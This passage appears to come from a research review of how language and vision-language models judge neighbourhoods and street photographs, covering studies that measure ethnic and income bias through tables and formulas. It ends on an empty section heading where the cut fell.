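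The coordinates made almost no difference to most of the models' ratings, though they should have been enough for a model that had learned how dangerous each location was. The first two columns of figures below show how much the ratings varied between Chicago neighbourhoods, in standard deviations. The last column shows how much lower each model rated mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles than neighbourhoods with few Hispanic residents and similar levels of violent crime.

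| Model | Spread in Chicago, coordinates only | Spread in Chicago, name only | Rating gap in Los Angeles, name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.58 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.61 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.06 | 1.15 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.13 | 0.92 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 1.49 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.12 | 1.67 | −2.30 |

Some of the information the names added was accurate. In Chicago, all seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more violent crime, and the correlation reached −0.80 for GPT-4o. The names also lowered ratings more where the share of Black residents was higher. But race and crime are too closely correlated in Chicago to tell from the ratings which one mattered. Nguyen and Lin looked for pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but different racial makeups, and found only eight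 they could use, too few for a firm result.

Los Angeles has more of the combinations that Chicago lacks. The Hispanic share of its neighbourhoods ranges from 4% to 92% and is much less closely tied to crime. Nguyen and Lin could form 28 pairs there, and all seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood lower. When they replaced the neighbourhood names with coordinates, the gap disappeared for every model except GPT-4o. The paired neighbourhoods differed in income as well as ethnicity, but the regression described in the first section also adjusted for income and gave the same result.

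Because recorded crime partly reflects where police patrol, Nguyen and Lin also separated homicide from offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as trespassing and drug dealing. In Los Angeles, where the two rates are almost unrelated, neighbourhoods with lower ratings tended to have higher homicide rates, but not higher rates of the offences that depend on patrols. The ratings therefore partly tracked real violence, which makes them look better informed but doesn't explain why Hispanic neighbourhoods received lower ratings than others with the same crime rate.

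In one of two further experiments with GPT-4o-mini, Nguyen and Lin paired each neighborhood's name with the other city, asking for instance about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles" when Englewood is in Chicago. The ratings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.89 between those for the true and false locations. Nguyen and Lin conclude that the rating depends on the name and not the place, although the model may have recognised Chicago's Englewood and ignored the wrong city.

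In the other experiment, the researchers told the model how each neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within its city. If the model had been using ethnicity to estimate crime, this should have removed the penalty. In Chicago, the link between the name's effect and the Black share of residents weakened from −0.50 to −0.33, but in Los Angeles, the link with the Hispanic share strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68.

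Leaving out the name isn't a good solution either, because both the useful information and the stereotype come from it. A model that sees only coordinates and rates every neighbourhood about 6 won't penalise Hispanic areas, but it also won't warn anyone about the most violent ones. Even with coordinates alone, GPT-4o's ratings varied considerably, and it still rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood in each Los Angeles pair about a third of a point lower.

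Models that knew the cities better tended to apply larger penalties. In Los Angeles, the correlation between a model's geographical knowledge and the strength of the demographic effect was −0.94, with negative values meaning that greater knowledge went with a larger penalty. In Chicago it was −0.47, which was not statistically significant, and seven models are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern holds, better knowledge of the world won't remove the bias.

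These results are about ethnicity more than poverty. Nguyen and Lin held income constant to isolate the effect of ethnicity, so their main finding doesn't show whether a poor neighbourhood's name lowers its rating when ethnicity and crime are equal.

These results come from text-only tests, so applying them to street photographs is an inference. It also requires the model to identify the neighbourhood, which it could do from a legible sign, a landmark or a place name in the prompt. Without such clues, reputation may affect how a model rates whole cities but not how it ranks the streets within them. Any lower rating for one street than another in the same city would then have to come from what the photograph shows.

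### From an estimate to a penalty

Howell and colleagues propose using their poverty estimates to track neighbourhoods between releases of official statistics and to decide where infrastructure needs repair. A model that couldn't detect poverty would be worse for those purposes and no fairer to the people who need the repairs.

The details that lead a model to put the terrace's income below average are still in the photograph when the user asks whether the street is safe. Removing one clue, such as the neighbourhood's name on the shop sign, would leave others in view, such as the cheap windows and old cars. Whether these clues lower the safety score depends on what else the model associates with them, including the negative words that CLIP links to poorer homes.

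## Positive and negative associations inside image encoders

Greene and colleagues measured CLIP's word associations in nearly a million photographs. CLIP linked poorer homes to negative words such as "sickness" and "grief", while photographs of richer homes were closer to words such as "joy". Models that write answers about images often use a CLIP-based encoder, so a negative association could reach the language model along with the picture.

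### How to calculate the association score

Greene and colleagues modelled their test on the implicit association test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. An encoder has no reaction times, so the researchers used the similarity between embeddings instead. They tested ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that OpenAI released in 2021, in four steps:

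1. Encode the photograph.
2. Encode 20 positive words, including "joy", "gift", "safe" and "beautiful", and 20 negative words, including "murder", "filth", "poverty" and "ugly".
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the photograph and each of the 40 words.
4. Average the 20 positive similarities, average the 20 negative ones and subtract the second average from the first.

For an image i, positive words p₁ to p₂₀ and negative words n₁ to n₂₀, the formula is:

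score(i) = [cos(i, p₁) + … + cos(i, p₂₀)] / 20 − [cos(i, n₁) + … + cos(i, n₂₀)] / 20

In an invented example, a photograph of a fitted kitchen has an average similarity of 0.212 to the positive words and 0.209 to the negative ones, so its score is +0.003. A photograph of a kitchen with an open fire has averages of 0.205 and 0.208, so its score is −0.003.

The score is the difference between the two averages, so if CLIP's match with the second kitchen weakened equally for every word, both averages would fall by the same amount and the score would stay the same. A lower score therefore means that the balance between positive and negative words has changed.

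The evidence is the differences in scores between homes, because the sign of a score means little by itself. If the researchers replaced one negative word with another whose similarity to every photograph was 0.05 lower, every score would rise by 0.0025. That would turn many negative scores positive but leave the differences between homes unchanged.

### Scores for richer and poorer homes

Greene and colleagues used three sets of photographs. The first came from Dollar Street, a project of the nonprofit Gapminder that documents homes around the world and records each family's income. They used 1,193 of its photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms in 54 countries. The families' monthly incomes ranged from $27 to $14,753. The other two came from Airbnb listings, excluding hotels and the more expensive half of the properties in each region.

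| Photographs | Measure of wealth | Coefficient | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (1,193) | Logarithm of family income | 0.00227 | 16%, together with national development |
| International Airbnb (118,690) | National development | 0.00677 | 18% |
| US Airbnb (795,856) | Average income of the county | 0.000165 | 10%, together with four other census factors |

All three coefficients are positive and statistically significant, so scores rose with wealth in every set. Their sizes aren't comparable because each measure of wealth has its own units. The percentages aren't comparable either, because the Dollar Street figure is for single photographs, while the Airbnb figures are for averages over whole countries or counties, where differences between individual homes largely cancel out.

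National development here means the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. In the Dollar Street set, the average score was −0.0026 for countries with low development, −0.0014 for medium, 0.0005 for high and 0.0027 for very high. Development no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included each family's income, so the scores followed household income more closely than national development.

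The Airbnb photographs are a harder test because hosts want their homes to look attractive. Scores still rose with national development, though GDP per person was not significant in an analysis that included 12 other national characteristics. In that analysis, scores were higher in countries with higher literacy, more tourism and older populations, and lower in countries with more infant and maternal deaths.

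In the United States, education had a larger coefficient (0.000403) than income. Unexpectedly, counties with a larger share of residents of colour had more positive scores (0.000344) after controlling for income, education and the other factors. Greene and colleagues conclude that CLIP had no substantial racial bias after accounting for socioeconomic differences.

That conclusion is limited because the adjustment would hide any penalty that minority areas receive for having lower incomes, just as controlling for neighbourhood would hide redlining. A county average also mixes rich and poor neighbourhoods, and people who let their homes on Airbnb may not be typical of the county.

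### Whether such small differences matter

The gap between the least and most developed countries in the Dollar Street set is 0.0053. Similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's similarities normally cover only a small part of that range. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) also found that positive and negative adjectives lie close together in CLIP's space. An image similar to one therefore tends to be similar to the other, so subtracting the two similarities leaves only a small difference.

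Small differences in similarity can still affect a classification because the softmax step magnifies them. Suppose a user gave CLIP one positive and one negative label, and their similarities to the image differed by the average score. At a temperature of 0.01, the positive label would get a probability of 57% for a home in a very highly developed country and 44% for one in a country with low development. The US income coefficient would change the probability by less than half a percentage point for each unit of the income measure. Real labels could differ by more or less than the average of 40 words.

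Another approach is to compare the gap with the ordinary spread of scores. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, use an effect size:

d = (average score of group X − average score of group Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

If the two invented kitchens were the averages of two groups and the standard deviation was 0.006, d would be 1, a large difference. With a standard deviation of 0.06, d would be only 0.1. The study by Greene and colleagues indicates the size of an effect by the share of variance it explains. Income and development accounted for 16% of the variation between Dollar Street photographs, which is a moderate effect by that standard, but most of the variation had other causes.

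### Poverty, dirt or prejudice

The word list is one reason a lower score doesn't prove that CLIP penalises poverty. "Poverty" is among the 20 negative words, so a poor home scores lower when CLIP correctly recognises it as poor. "Filth", "rotten", "stink", "pollute" and "ugly" could also describe a dirty or damaged room.

Because the published scores average 20 words, "poverty" alone could account for the gap of 0.0053 only if its similarity were 0.106 higher for homes in the least developed countries, which is implausibly large for CLIP. If all six words contributed equally, each would need to be only about 0.018 higher. A few words for poverty and dirt could therefore produce the whole gap, even if "murder" and "hatred" matched rich and poor homes equally well. Greene and colleagues also mention "sickness" and "grief" among the concepts that CLIP aligned with poorer homes, and neither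 word describes a room's condition. But the published averages don't show how much each word contributed.

The researchers also didn't hold visible conditions constant, so the raw gap they measured could reflect damaged walls or poor lighting. The Airbnb results make dirt a less likely explanation, since hosts usually tidy up before taking photographs, but nobody rated the rooms for cleanliness or repair.

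Applying the result to streets assumes that it holds beyond images of homes. All three sets showed homes, and the Dollar Street test used only interiors. Some class cues found on streets, such as cheap window frames, also appear indoors, but others, such as old cars and hand-painted shop signs, were largely or entirely missing from the test.

More recent work shows that CLIP's embeddings contain far more information about valence than the 40-word test suggests. For *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments*, Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) collected about 120 pleasantness ratings from Japanese adults for each of 1,544 photographs of indoor and outdoor spaces, none containing people or text. They then trained a linear formula to predict each photograph's average rating from its embedding by ViT-B/16, another early version of CLIP. On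 photographs held back from training, the predictions accounted for 86.5% of the variation in average ratings.

Photographs with similar embeddings had similar ratings, so the ratings could be predicted even without a trained formula. When Yonekura and colleagues averaged the ratings of the five photographs closest to each image, the average correlated at 0.914 with the image's own rating. Language isn't essential for predicting ratings, since an encoder trained on labelled images without captions still accounted for 77.6% of the variation.

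The study has no income data, so it can't show whether CLIP rates poor places below equally tidy rich ones. It does show that a scoring formula trained on CLIP embeddings can closely reproduce human ratings, including the prejudices in them.

A negative association may also come from the words. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) examined how adjectives affect systems that use CLIP to score captions. CLIP's text encoder placed "cheap" towards the negative end of a line from negative to positive words. But adding "cheap" to a caption raised its score slightly, while adding "expensive" lowered it.

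### Slums, jail cells and vague answers

The association score measures similarities that may never appear in a model's output. Greene and colleagues also tested explicit labels, starting with six older image classifiers that could choose only from a fixed list of 365 scene types. The researchers marked nine of these types as potentially offensive when applied to someone's home, including "slum", "jail cell", "junkyard" and "landfill".

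At least one of the nine labels appeared among a network's five most likely labels for 27% of the Dollar Street photographs, and the rate fell steeply as family income rose. For the US Airbnb photographs the rate was 1.4%, and it was also higher in poorer counties. The networks were also less certain about homes in US counties with more residents of colour, even after adjustment for income. This differs from the CLIP result, so findings from one kind of model may not apply to another.

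The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4V for a single free-form label for the type of place in each photograph. GPT-4V is an early multimodal model that newer ones have long since replaced. The table gives its results for Dollar Street.

| National development | Correct | Vague | Potentially offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% | 3% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 2% |
| High | 79% | 15% | 0.6% |
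| Very high | 91% | 5% | 0% |

Vague answers included "room" and "dwelling". Greene and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V may have chosen broader terms when it was uncertain, or that OpenAI may have trained it to avoid offensive ones. If the second explanation is right, a neutral answer could hide a negative association, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The accuracy gap nearly disappeared on international Airbnb photographs. GPT-4V was right 79% of the time for countries with low development and 82% for those with very high development, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It gave no offensive labels, but it still used vague terms more often for less developed countries. The contrast with Dollar Street suggests that GPT-4V had trouble with the homes of poor families rather than with all homes in poor countries. In the United States, accuracy ranged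 from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones, but this test covered only seven counties.

Other research on explicit labels has focused on people. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that several models, including CLIP, were four to seven times more likely to give harmful labels to people with darker skin than to those with lighter skin. Better performance on standard tests didn't necessarily reduce the disparity.

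### Failing to recognise poor homes

Before the work on valence, researchers had shown that CLIP was worse at recognising what was in poor homes. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, compared Dollar Street photographs with descriptions such as "This is a photo of a toilet". They divided the photographs into four income groups of about equal size and calculated the average similarity between the photographs in each group and their correct descriptions.

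| Monthly household income | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| $195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

The poorest group scored lowest with all three versions of CLIP, including the largest, but the top two groups scored almost the same. The correlation between income and similarity for ViT-B/32 was 0.35.

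These small differences had large consequences when Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to pick the best matches for each description from the whole collection. CLIP missed 86.5% of the relevant photographs from the poorest group. For "toilet paper", it found 86.5% of the relevant photographs from the richest group but only 7.3% from the poorest, where families might use leaves, grass or newspaper instead.

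This is a failure of recognition and doesn't show that CLIP associates poor homes with anything negative. Part of the problem is the labels. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaced object names, such as "bed", with their functions, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". This reduced CLIP's performance gap between high- and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points.

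Newer encoders still recognize objects more accurately in homes at some income levels than at others. *SigLIP 2* (2025) tested a later family of encoders on Dollar Street homes and reports gaps of 28 to 33 percentage points, depending on the version, between the income levels with the best and worst results. The developers had also adjusted the training data to reduce gender bias. In one large version, the measured tendency to associate random objects with men was 7.3%, down from 35.5% in its predecessor, but the income gap narrowed only from 32.0 to 31.1 points.

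The accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes may not close as models improve. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a way to predict how well models handle unfamiliar images, found that better models were more accurate for all income groups in Dollar Street but improved most on images from richer homes.

No published study appears to repeat the 40-word test on newer encoders and compare the scores with income. The recognition results can't substitute for such a study, because a model could identify a straw mat as a bed and still associate it with "grief", or fail to identify it without any negative association.

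### What training data predict

If an encoder learned its associations from captions, changing the captions should change the associations. The strongest evidence comes from Ghate and colleagues, whose study supplied the effect size above. They applied 26 association tests to 131 CLIP models, which gave 3,406 results. Some tests checked whether the models placed flowers closer than insects to pleasant words or images, or musical instruments closer than weapons. Others compared racial groups, women with men, and young people with old.

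The researchers then used a regression to test which features of a model predicted its effect sizes. Training data had a significant effect, while the model's architecture, its size and the amount of data did not. Models trained on OpenAI's original data had effect sizes 0.351 higher than those trained on CC12M, a dataset whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. The largest increase over CC12M, 0.608, was for models trained on data that a neural network had selected for quality, a filtering method that also improved performance on standard tests.

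These were existing models whose training datasets differed in many ways, so the regression shows that the choice of data matters but not which captions are responsible.

The study didn't test socioeconomic status. About 79% of all its results matched the direction of human associations, but the average effects for race and age ran in the opposite direction when the researchers compared images of people with words, which is the set-up closest to the test of homes. An encoder may therefore lack or reverse a stereotype that is common among people, so it isn't safe to assume that encoders share human associations about class.

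The evidence on how training data affects income bias again concerns recognition. *No Filter* (2024) compared encoders trained on image captions from around the world with encoders trained only on English ones. Restricting the data to English reduced accuracy on Dollar Street, disproportionately for low-income and non-Western households. No study has tested whether it also makes the associations with poor homes more negative.

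### From associations to search results

An association inside an encoder matters in practice only if it affects what the system returns. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, used photographs of faces to test this in BLIP-2 and two versions of CLIP, all of which link images and text. In one experiment, they measured whether each face was closer to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 words that best matched the face, out of about 20,000, and averaged human ratings of how positive those 500 were.

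Faces with more negative associations inside the encoder retrieved more negative words. The correlation between these associations and the search results averaged 0.83 across 114 analyses, which covered six combinations of race and gender and searches in both directions. Images and descriptions of Black women had the most negative associations overall.

The high correlation is partly to be expected, because the association score and the search use the same similarities. The researchers respond that the correlation varied between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved images from text, for instance, it was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men. The correlation also shows only that the two measures rank items similarly, not how much worse the results are for any group.

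The experiment didn't include homes or streets. Suppose the same link holds for them, and CLIP associates poor streets with negative words for reasons other than their condition. A planner who used CLIP to search a street-view archive for "pleasant street" would then find fewer poor streets than their condition warrants.

The link between an encoder's associations and a model's behaviour is less certain for models that write answers. The three models in the experiment searched without further training for the task, and earlier studies that the team cites found that internal associations poorly predicted a model's behaviour after additional training. Models that write answers receive a lot of this training, which could weaken the encoder's negative associations or teach the model not to express them. The sentiment labels they write therefore need a separate test.

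## Sentiment labels and written descriptions

A multimodal model that generates text can label a street photograph directly, for example as "negative". It can also write a description of the photograph, which a text-only model then labels. The second method lets researchers read the text that the label was based on.

### From a description to a label

Both methods appear in a comparison by da Silva, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Sentiment?* The researchers used GPT-4o mini, MiniGPT-4 and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For a direct label, they told the model to pick one sentiment class and not to describe the image. The method with a description had two steps:

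1. The multimodal model received the photograph and the instruction "Describe this image in details."
2. A text-only model received the description, without the photograph, and chose a label from a list such as positive, neutral and negative.

The text-only model never sees the street. Whatever the description leaves out can't affect the label, while any word in it can.

One photograph showed overflowing bins. GPT-4o mini described the garbage around them, but also wrote of a "neglected or low-maintenance environment" and a "sense of abandonment". The text-only model labelled this description negative, which matched the human label. The word "neglected" had a visible basis here, but it was an interpretation of the litter rather than another observation. The same litter therefore gave the text-only model several reasons to choose "negative".

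Omissions can change a label too. In another photograph, human raters noticed trash and a lack of maintenance, but none of the three models mentioned the pile of trash. They described parked cars, a few pedestrians and a calm atmosphere, and all the text models the team had trained for the task chose "neutral" instead of "negative".

### The PerceptSent photographs

The human labels came from PerceptSent, an image set that *Perceptsent* (Lopes, 2022) introduced to study how viewers' perceptions shape their judgements. It contains 5,000 photographs from Instagram, Flickr and NYC311, New York's service for reporting problems such as uncollected rubbish. About 92% show outdoor scenes. Five people, mostly recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated each photograph as negative, slightly negative, neutral, slightly positive or positive. They also recorded what they perceived,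 such as "nature" or "lack of maintenance".

The raters often disagreed. All five chose the same label for only 446 photographs, or for 1,680 after the researchers merged the "slightly" labels with the stronger ones. The table shows how closely three systems matched the majority label. The F-score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of a system's labels that are correct with the share of photographs it finds that should have each label. The Gemini results come from tests the team added in 2026.

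| Photographs included | Number | GPT-4o mini, direct label | Gemini, direct label | GPT-4o mini description, trained text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 raters agree, five labels | 3,566 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 58.4 |
| At least 3 raters agree, three labels | 4,506 | 61.2 | 69.8 | 77.5 |
| All 5 raters agree, five labels | 446 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| All 5 raters agree, three labels | 1,680 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 95.8 |

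The best system combined GPT-4o mini's descriptions with ModernBERT, a text model that the researchers had trained on descriptions paired with human labels. It scored 95.8 on the third of the photographs that people found easiest to judge. The systems did much worse on photographs that divided the raters, as a photograph of a clean street of cheap houses probably would.

As with Place Pulse, matching the raters can mean copying their prejudices. One PerceptSent photograph shows a person sitting on a pavement with a sign. Some raters wrote "beggar" and "poverty", and the majority label was negative. A model trained on this example learns to connect visible poverty with a negative label. But a negative label doesn't show whether the raters felt sorry for the person or thought badly of the street.

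da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may reflect cultural bias and the raters' own interpretations. They didn't compare the results by income or class, so their study can't show whether the models penalise poor streets.

### How a class cue could change the label

A description can turn negative even when there is no litter in the scene. The swept terrace has cheap window frames and old cars, and a model could accurately mention either.

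A simple word-counting program shows how much one word can matter. VADER gives each word in its dictionary a positive or negative rating, adds up the ratings in a text and converts the total T into a score between −1 and 1:

score = T / √(T² + 15)

da Silva and colleagues applied VADER to the models' descriptions, counting scores above 0.5 as positive, scores below −0.5 as negative and everything else as neutral. In an invented example, "tidy" has a rating of +1.5, "peaceful" +1.0 and "cheap" −1.5, and the other words have none.

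| Description of the same terrace | Total | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tidy, peaceful street of terraced houses | 2.5 | 0.54 | Positive |
| A tidy, peaceful street of terraced houses with cheap windows | 1.0 | 0.25 | Neutral |
| A tidy street of terraced houses | 1.5 | 0.36 | Neutral |

In the second row, a class cue lowers the label even though the street is just as clean. In the third, the model writes nothing negative but leaves out a compliment. A model could therefore penalize poor streets by omitting praise, which is harder to notice than criticism.

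VADER uses a fixed dictionary, while language models weigh words in context. VADER still did about as well on these descriptions as networks the team had trained on the photographs, so much of the relevant information was in the wording.

Human raters judged a photograph of a rubbish bin slightly negative. GPT-4o mini described the bin but added that the atmosphere looked "calm and residential, typical of a suburban area". The researchers suspect that this phrase led some text models to choose a milder label. If models write such phrases more often about leafy suburbs than about equally quiet terraces, the terraces could get worse labels. The study didn't test this, because it didn't compare equally tidy streets in richer and poorer areas.

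### An early comparison with income in Chicago

Researchers compared image sentiment with local income before multimodal models could write useful descriptions. For *OutdoorSent* (de Oliveira, Dorini and colleagues, 2020), thirty volunteers, mostly undergraduates, graded 1,950 outdoor Flickr photographs of Chicago on a scale from negative to positive. The researchers trained a small image-classification network on the grades and applied it to 17,469 Chicago photographs. The network labelled 8,492 as positive, 8,584 as neutral and 393 as negative.

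The researchers then grouped the photographs by the median household income of the census tract. Positive photographs were slightly less common in tracts below $50,000 and in those between $50,000 and $100,000. They were clearly more common in tracts above $100,000.

This gap is unadjusted, and an obvious alternative explanation is that people on Flickr choose what to photograph. The positive pictures from high-income tracts tended to show sculptures, buildings and sights, while those from low-income tracts showed more outdoor sports, nature and houses. A street-view car, by contrast, photographs every street it drives along.

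The negative labels are even weaker evidence. There were few of them, and they included labels on photographs of a smiling baby and a family picnic. In tests on labelled photographs, the network was right about 62% of the time. About 80% of the negative photographs in the labelled set showed problems such as rubbish, graffiti, potholes or poor maintenance, so the network had many examples of disorder to learn from. The study is an early example of sentiment varying with income, but it can't separate a reaction to class from a reaction to upkeep or scenery.

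### Regional differences in 3,000 street scenes

Street-view images remove the photographer's choice of subject. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash described 3,000 street-view images from Google and Baidu. The images covered 20 regions of the world. About four in five showed cities, and the rest towns.

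The researchers told the models to write 55 to 75 words using only visible evidence, without identifying the location or speculating about hidden social facts. A neutral prompt asked for the most noticeable features and the overall character of the place. Seven other prompts each asked for the impression of a person with a cultural background from a particular region, such as Sub-Saharan Africa. The three models produced 72,000 descriptions across the eight prompts.

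As in the PerceptSent experiment, a separate text model judged the descriptions. The classifier, SiEBERT, estimated how likely each text was to be positive or negative:

sentiment = probability of positive − probability of negative

SiEBERT has no neutral category, so the positive and negative probabilities add up to 1. A sentiment score of 0.8 therefore means a 90% probability of positive and a 10% probability of negative. The table shows the results of the neutral prompt for ten of the 20 regions.

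| Region shown | Images | Average of three models | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 150 | 0.968 | 0.951–0.997 |
| Pacific islands | 150 | 0.949 | 0.907–0.972 |
| Northern America | 150 | 0.918 | 0.826–0.971 |
| Middle Africa | 103 | 0.915 | 0.776–0.992 |
| Eastern Africa | 153 | 0.895 | 0.795–0.983 |
| Eastern Europe | 182 | 0.890 | 0.820–0.953 |
| Northern Africa | 97 | 0.837 | 0.564–0.975 |
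| Central Asia | 150 | 0.801 | 0.558–0.956 |
| Western Africa | 150 | 0.798 | 0.580–0.911 |
| Caribbean | 76 | 0.772 | 0.508–0.970 |

The nine regions with the lowest sentiment were all in the Global South, defined here as everywhere outside Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand. The simple average of the regional figures is 0.918 for the six Global North regions and 0.863 for the other fourteen. However, five Global South regions were in the top ten: the Pacific islands, Middle Africa, South-eastern Asia, Central America and Eastern Africa.

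Some of the lowest regional averages are low largely because of one model. The figures for Northern Africa imply that two models averaged about 0.97, close to the result for Australia and New Zealand, while the third averaged only 0.564. In Western Africa, two of the three models also averaged above 0.9. A user's choice of model could therefore affect the score more than the region in the photograph does.

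The type of scene explains part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues had grouped the images by visual similarity. When they adjusted the regional averages for these groups, the overall regional pattern remained, but sentiment rose from 0.798 to 0.848 for Western Africa, from 0.801 to 0.839 for Central Asia, from 0.772 to 0.803 for the Caribbean and from 0.895 to 0.915 for Eastern Africa.

The gap that remains after that adjustment doesn't necessarily indicate class bias. Two streets can look broadly alike even if only one has litter, so the gap could still reflect disorder. Grouping streets by appearance can also hide a class penalty, as adjusting for building materials would.

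Regional differences don't directly measure income bias either. The study didn't record the income of any street, and every region has rich and poor areas. The order of the regions also doesn't follow wealth. Middle Africa is far poorer than the Caribbean, but its streets got more positive descriptions. Vegetation, weather, building styles and camera car routes could all affect the tone of the descriptions.

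### Models write more positively than people

These differences are all between very positive scores. Zhao and colleagues also compared the models with human writers, using 1,000 photographs from Geograph Britain and Ireland, a volunteer project to photograph and describe the whole of both islands. The human texts had an average sentiment of 0.387 (69% positive in SiEBERT's terms), while the models' averages for the same photographs ranged from 0.823 to 0.975 (91% to 99% positive).

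This is evidence that the models don't describe streets harshly. Even the Caribbean's average of 0.772 is about twice the human figure for Britain and Ireland, although the two sets of photographs aren't directly comparable. Some of the difference may also come from the task. Geograph's volunteers wrote whatever they wanted about a place, while the researchers asked the models for an impression of its character. A dry sentence about a bridge has no obvious sentiment, but SiEBERT still scores it as some mixture of positive and negative.

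A generally positive tone doesn't rule out bias between poor and rich streets. If a model adds the same amount of praise to every description, the gap in tone between them stays the same. If nearly every description is close to maximum positivity, the gap may become too small to see in the sentiment labels, even though the wording still differs.

The models' descriptions were also more alike than the human ones. The researchers converted the texts into embeddings and measured their average distance from their group's centre, which was 0.734 for the human texts and 0.391 to 0.418 for the models' texts. Anyone using such descriptions to represent public opinion would lose much of the disagreement between people.

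### Changing the observer instead of the street

The regional prompts told the models which region's perspective to imitate. The neutral prompt, which specified no observer, produced descriptions closest to those written from the perspective of Europe and Northern America. The average distance was 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other six perspectives. When the models also scored the scenes from 0 to 100, the regional prompts changed the wealth scores most and the safety scores almost as much.

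Persona prompts can also give the observer a social class. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL 8B label 50 PerceptSent photographs while answering as different people. They combined two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personality types into 24 personas, and ran each persona 50 times. This produced 1,200 "agents" and almost 60,000 labels.

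This design varies the class of the imagined observer and leaves the street unchanged. It would show whether a "low-income" persona judges the swept terrace differently from a "high-income" one, but not whether either persona prefers a wealthier street that is just as tidy.

The researchers converted the labels to numbers from −2 for negative to +2 for positive.

| Persona attribute | Average label |
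|---|---|
| Economic status | Low income −0.32, high income −0.04 |
| Personality | Pragmatic −0.25, analytical −0.21, empathetic −0.08 |
| Politics | Conservative −0.23, progressive −0.13 |
| Gender | −0.18 for both |

Economic status had the largest effect, but it was modest. The difference of 0.28 is about a quarter of the step between one label and the next. In a random pair of labels, one from each income group, the high-income persona's label would be more positive about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if economic status had no effect.

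The result is statistically significant largely because there were so many labels, but the labels weren't independent. Agents with the same persona received the same prompt and usually gave the same answer. The experiment is closer to 24 observers looking at 50 photographs than to a survey of 1,200 people.

The personas also made the model use extreme labels more often. It chose "negative" or "positive", without "slightly", in 77.8% of cases, compared with 65% to 66% without a persona and 35.3% for humans. A small difference between two tidy streets may disappear if both get the same extreme label, or look much larger than it is if they fall on either side of the boundary between two labels.

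Adding personas didn't bring the model's labels closer to those of the human raters. With five possible labels, its F-score was 31 with personas and 43 without. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first score combines about 1,200 answers per photograph and the second only five. Still, it gives no reason to think that personas can replace human raters.

A label might hide differences that appear in the wording. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (da Silva, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by analysing the texts that accompanied Qwen3-VL's labels and repeating the experiment with Gemma 4. For each photograph, the models wrote a caption describing the scene and a one-sentence justification of the label.

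In the clearest test, the researchers changed only the income of a conservative, analytical woman from low to high and removed the randomness from the models' answers. They then measured the similarity between the two versions of each text, with a score of 1 meaning identical embeddings.

| Similarity between low- and high-income versions | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.960 | 0.823 |
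| Justifications | 0.612 | 0.554 |

For almost half of the photographs, Qwen3-VL wrote identical captions for both income levels, but its justifications always differed. In the main experiment, economic status changed the justifications more than politics, personality or gender did. Some of Gemma 4's low-income personas wrote more often about accidents and neglect, while some high-income ones wrote more about peaceful scenes and architecture. The researchers didn't test whether this pattern was consistent.

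The prompt accounts for some of the contrast between captions and justifications, because the models had to write an objective caption "independently of your persona" but a justification in the persona's own voice. The justifications may also have repeated clues from the prompt, such as a reference to being poor. The experiment shows that the models follow these instructions and connect income with certain ways of talking about a street, but not that people with low incomes talk that way. Da Silva and colleagues warn against treating the output as the views of real income groups.

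*Social Inequality in Sight* (Shen, Liu and Liu, 2026) studies real residents in Hong Kong. It compares the sentiment of 61,080 geotagged tweets from 540 housing estates with scores for how the surrounding streets look. Poorer estates had lower-scoring streets, but better street conditions were associated with larger gains in sentiment there than in richer estates. The tweets may not be about the streets, and the study has income data for each estate but not for each writer. The street scores came from a model trained on Place Pulse, so they may themselves penalize streets for looking poor.

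## Scores for safety, wealth and disorder

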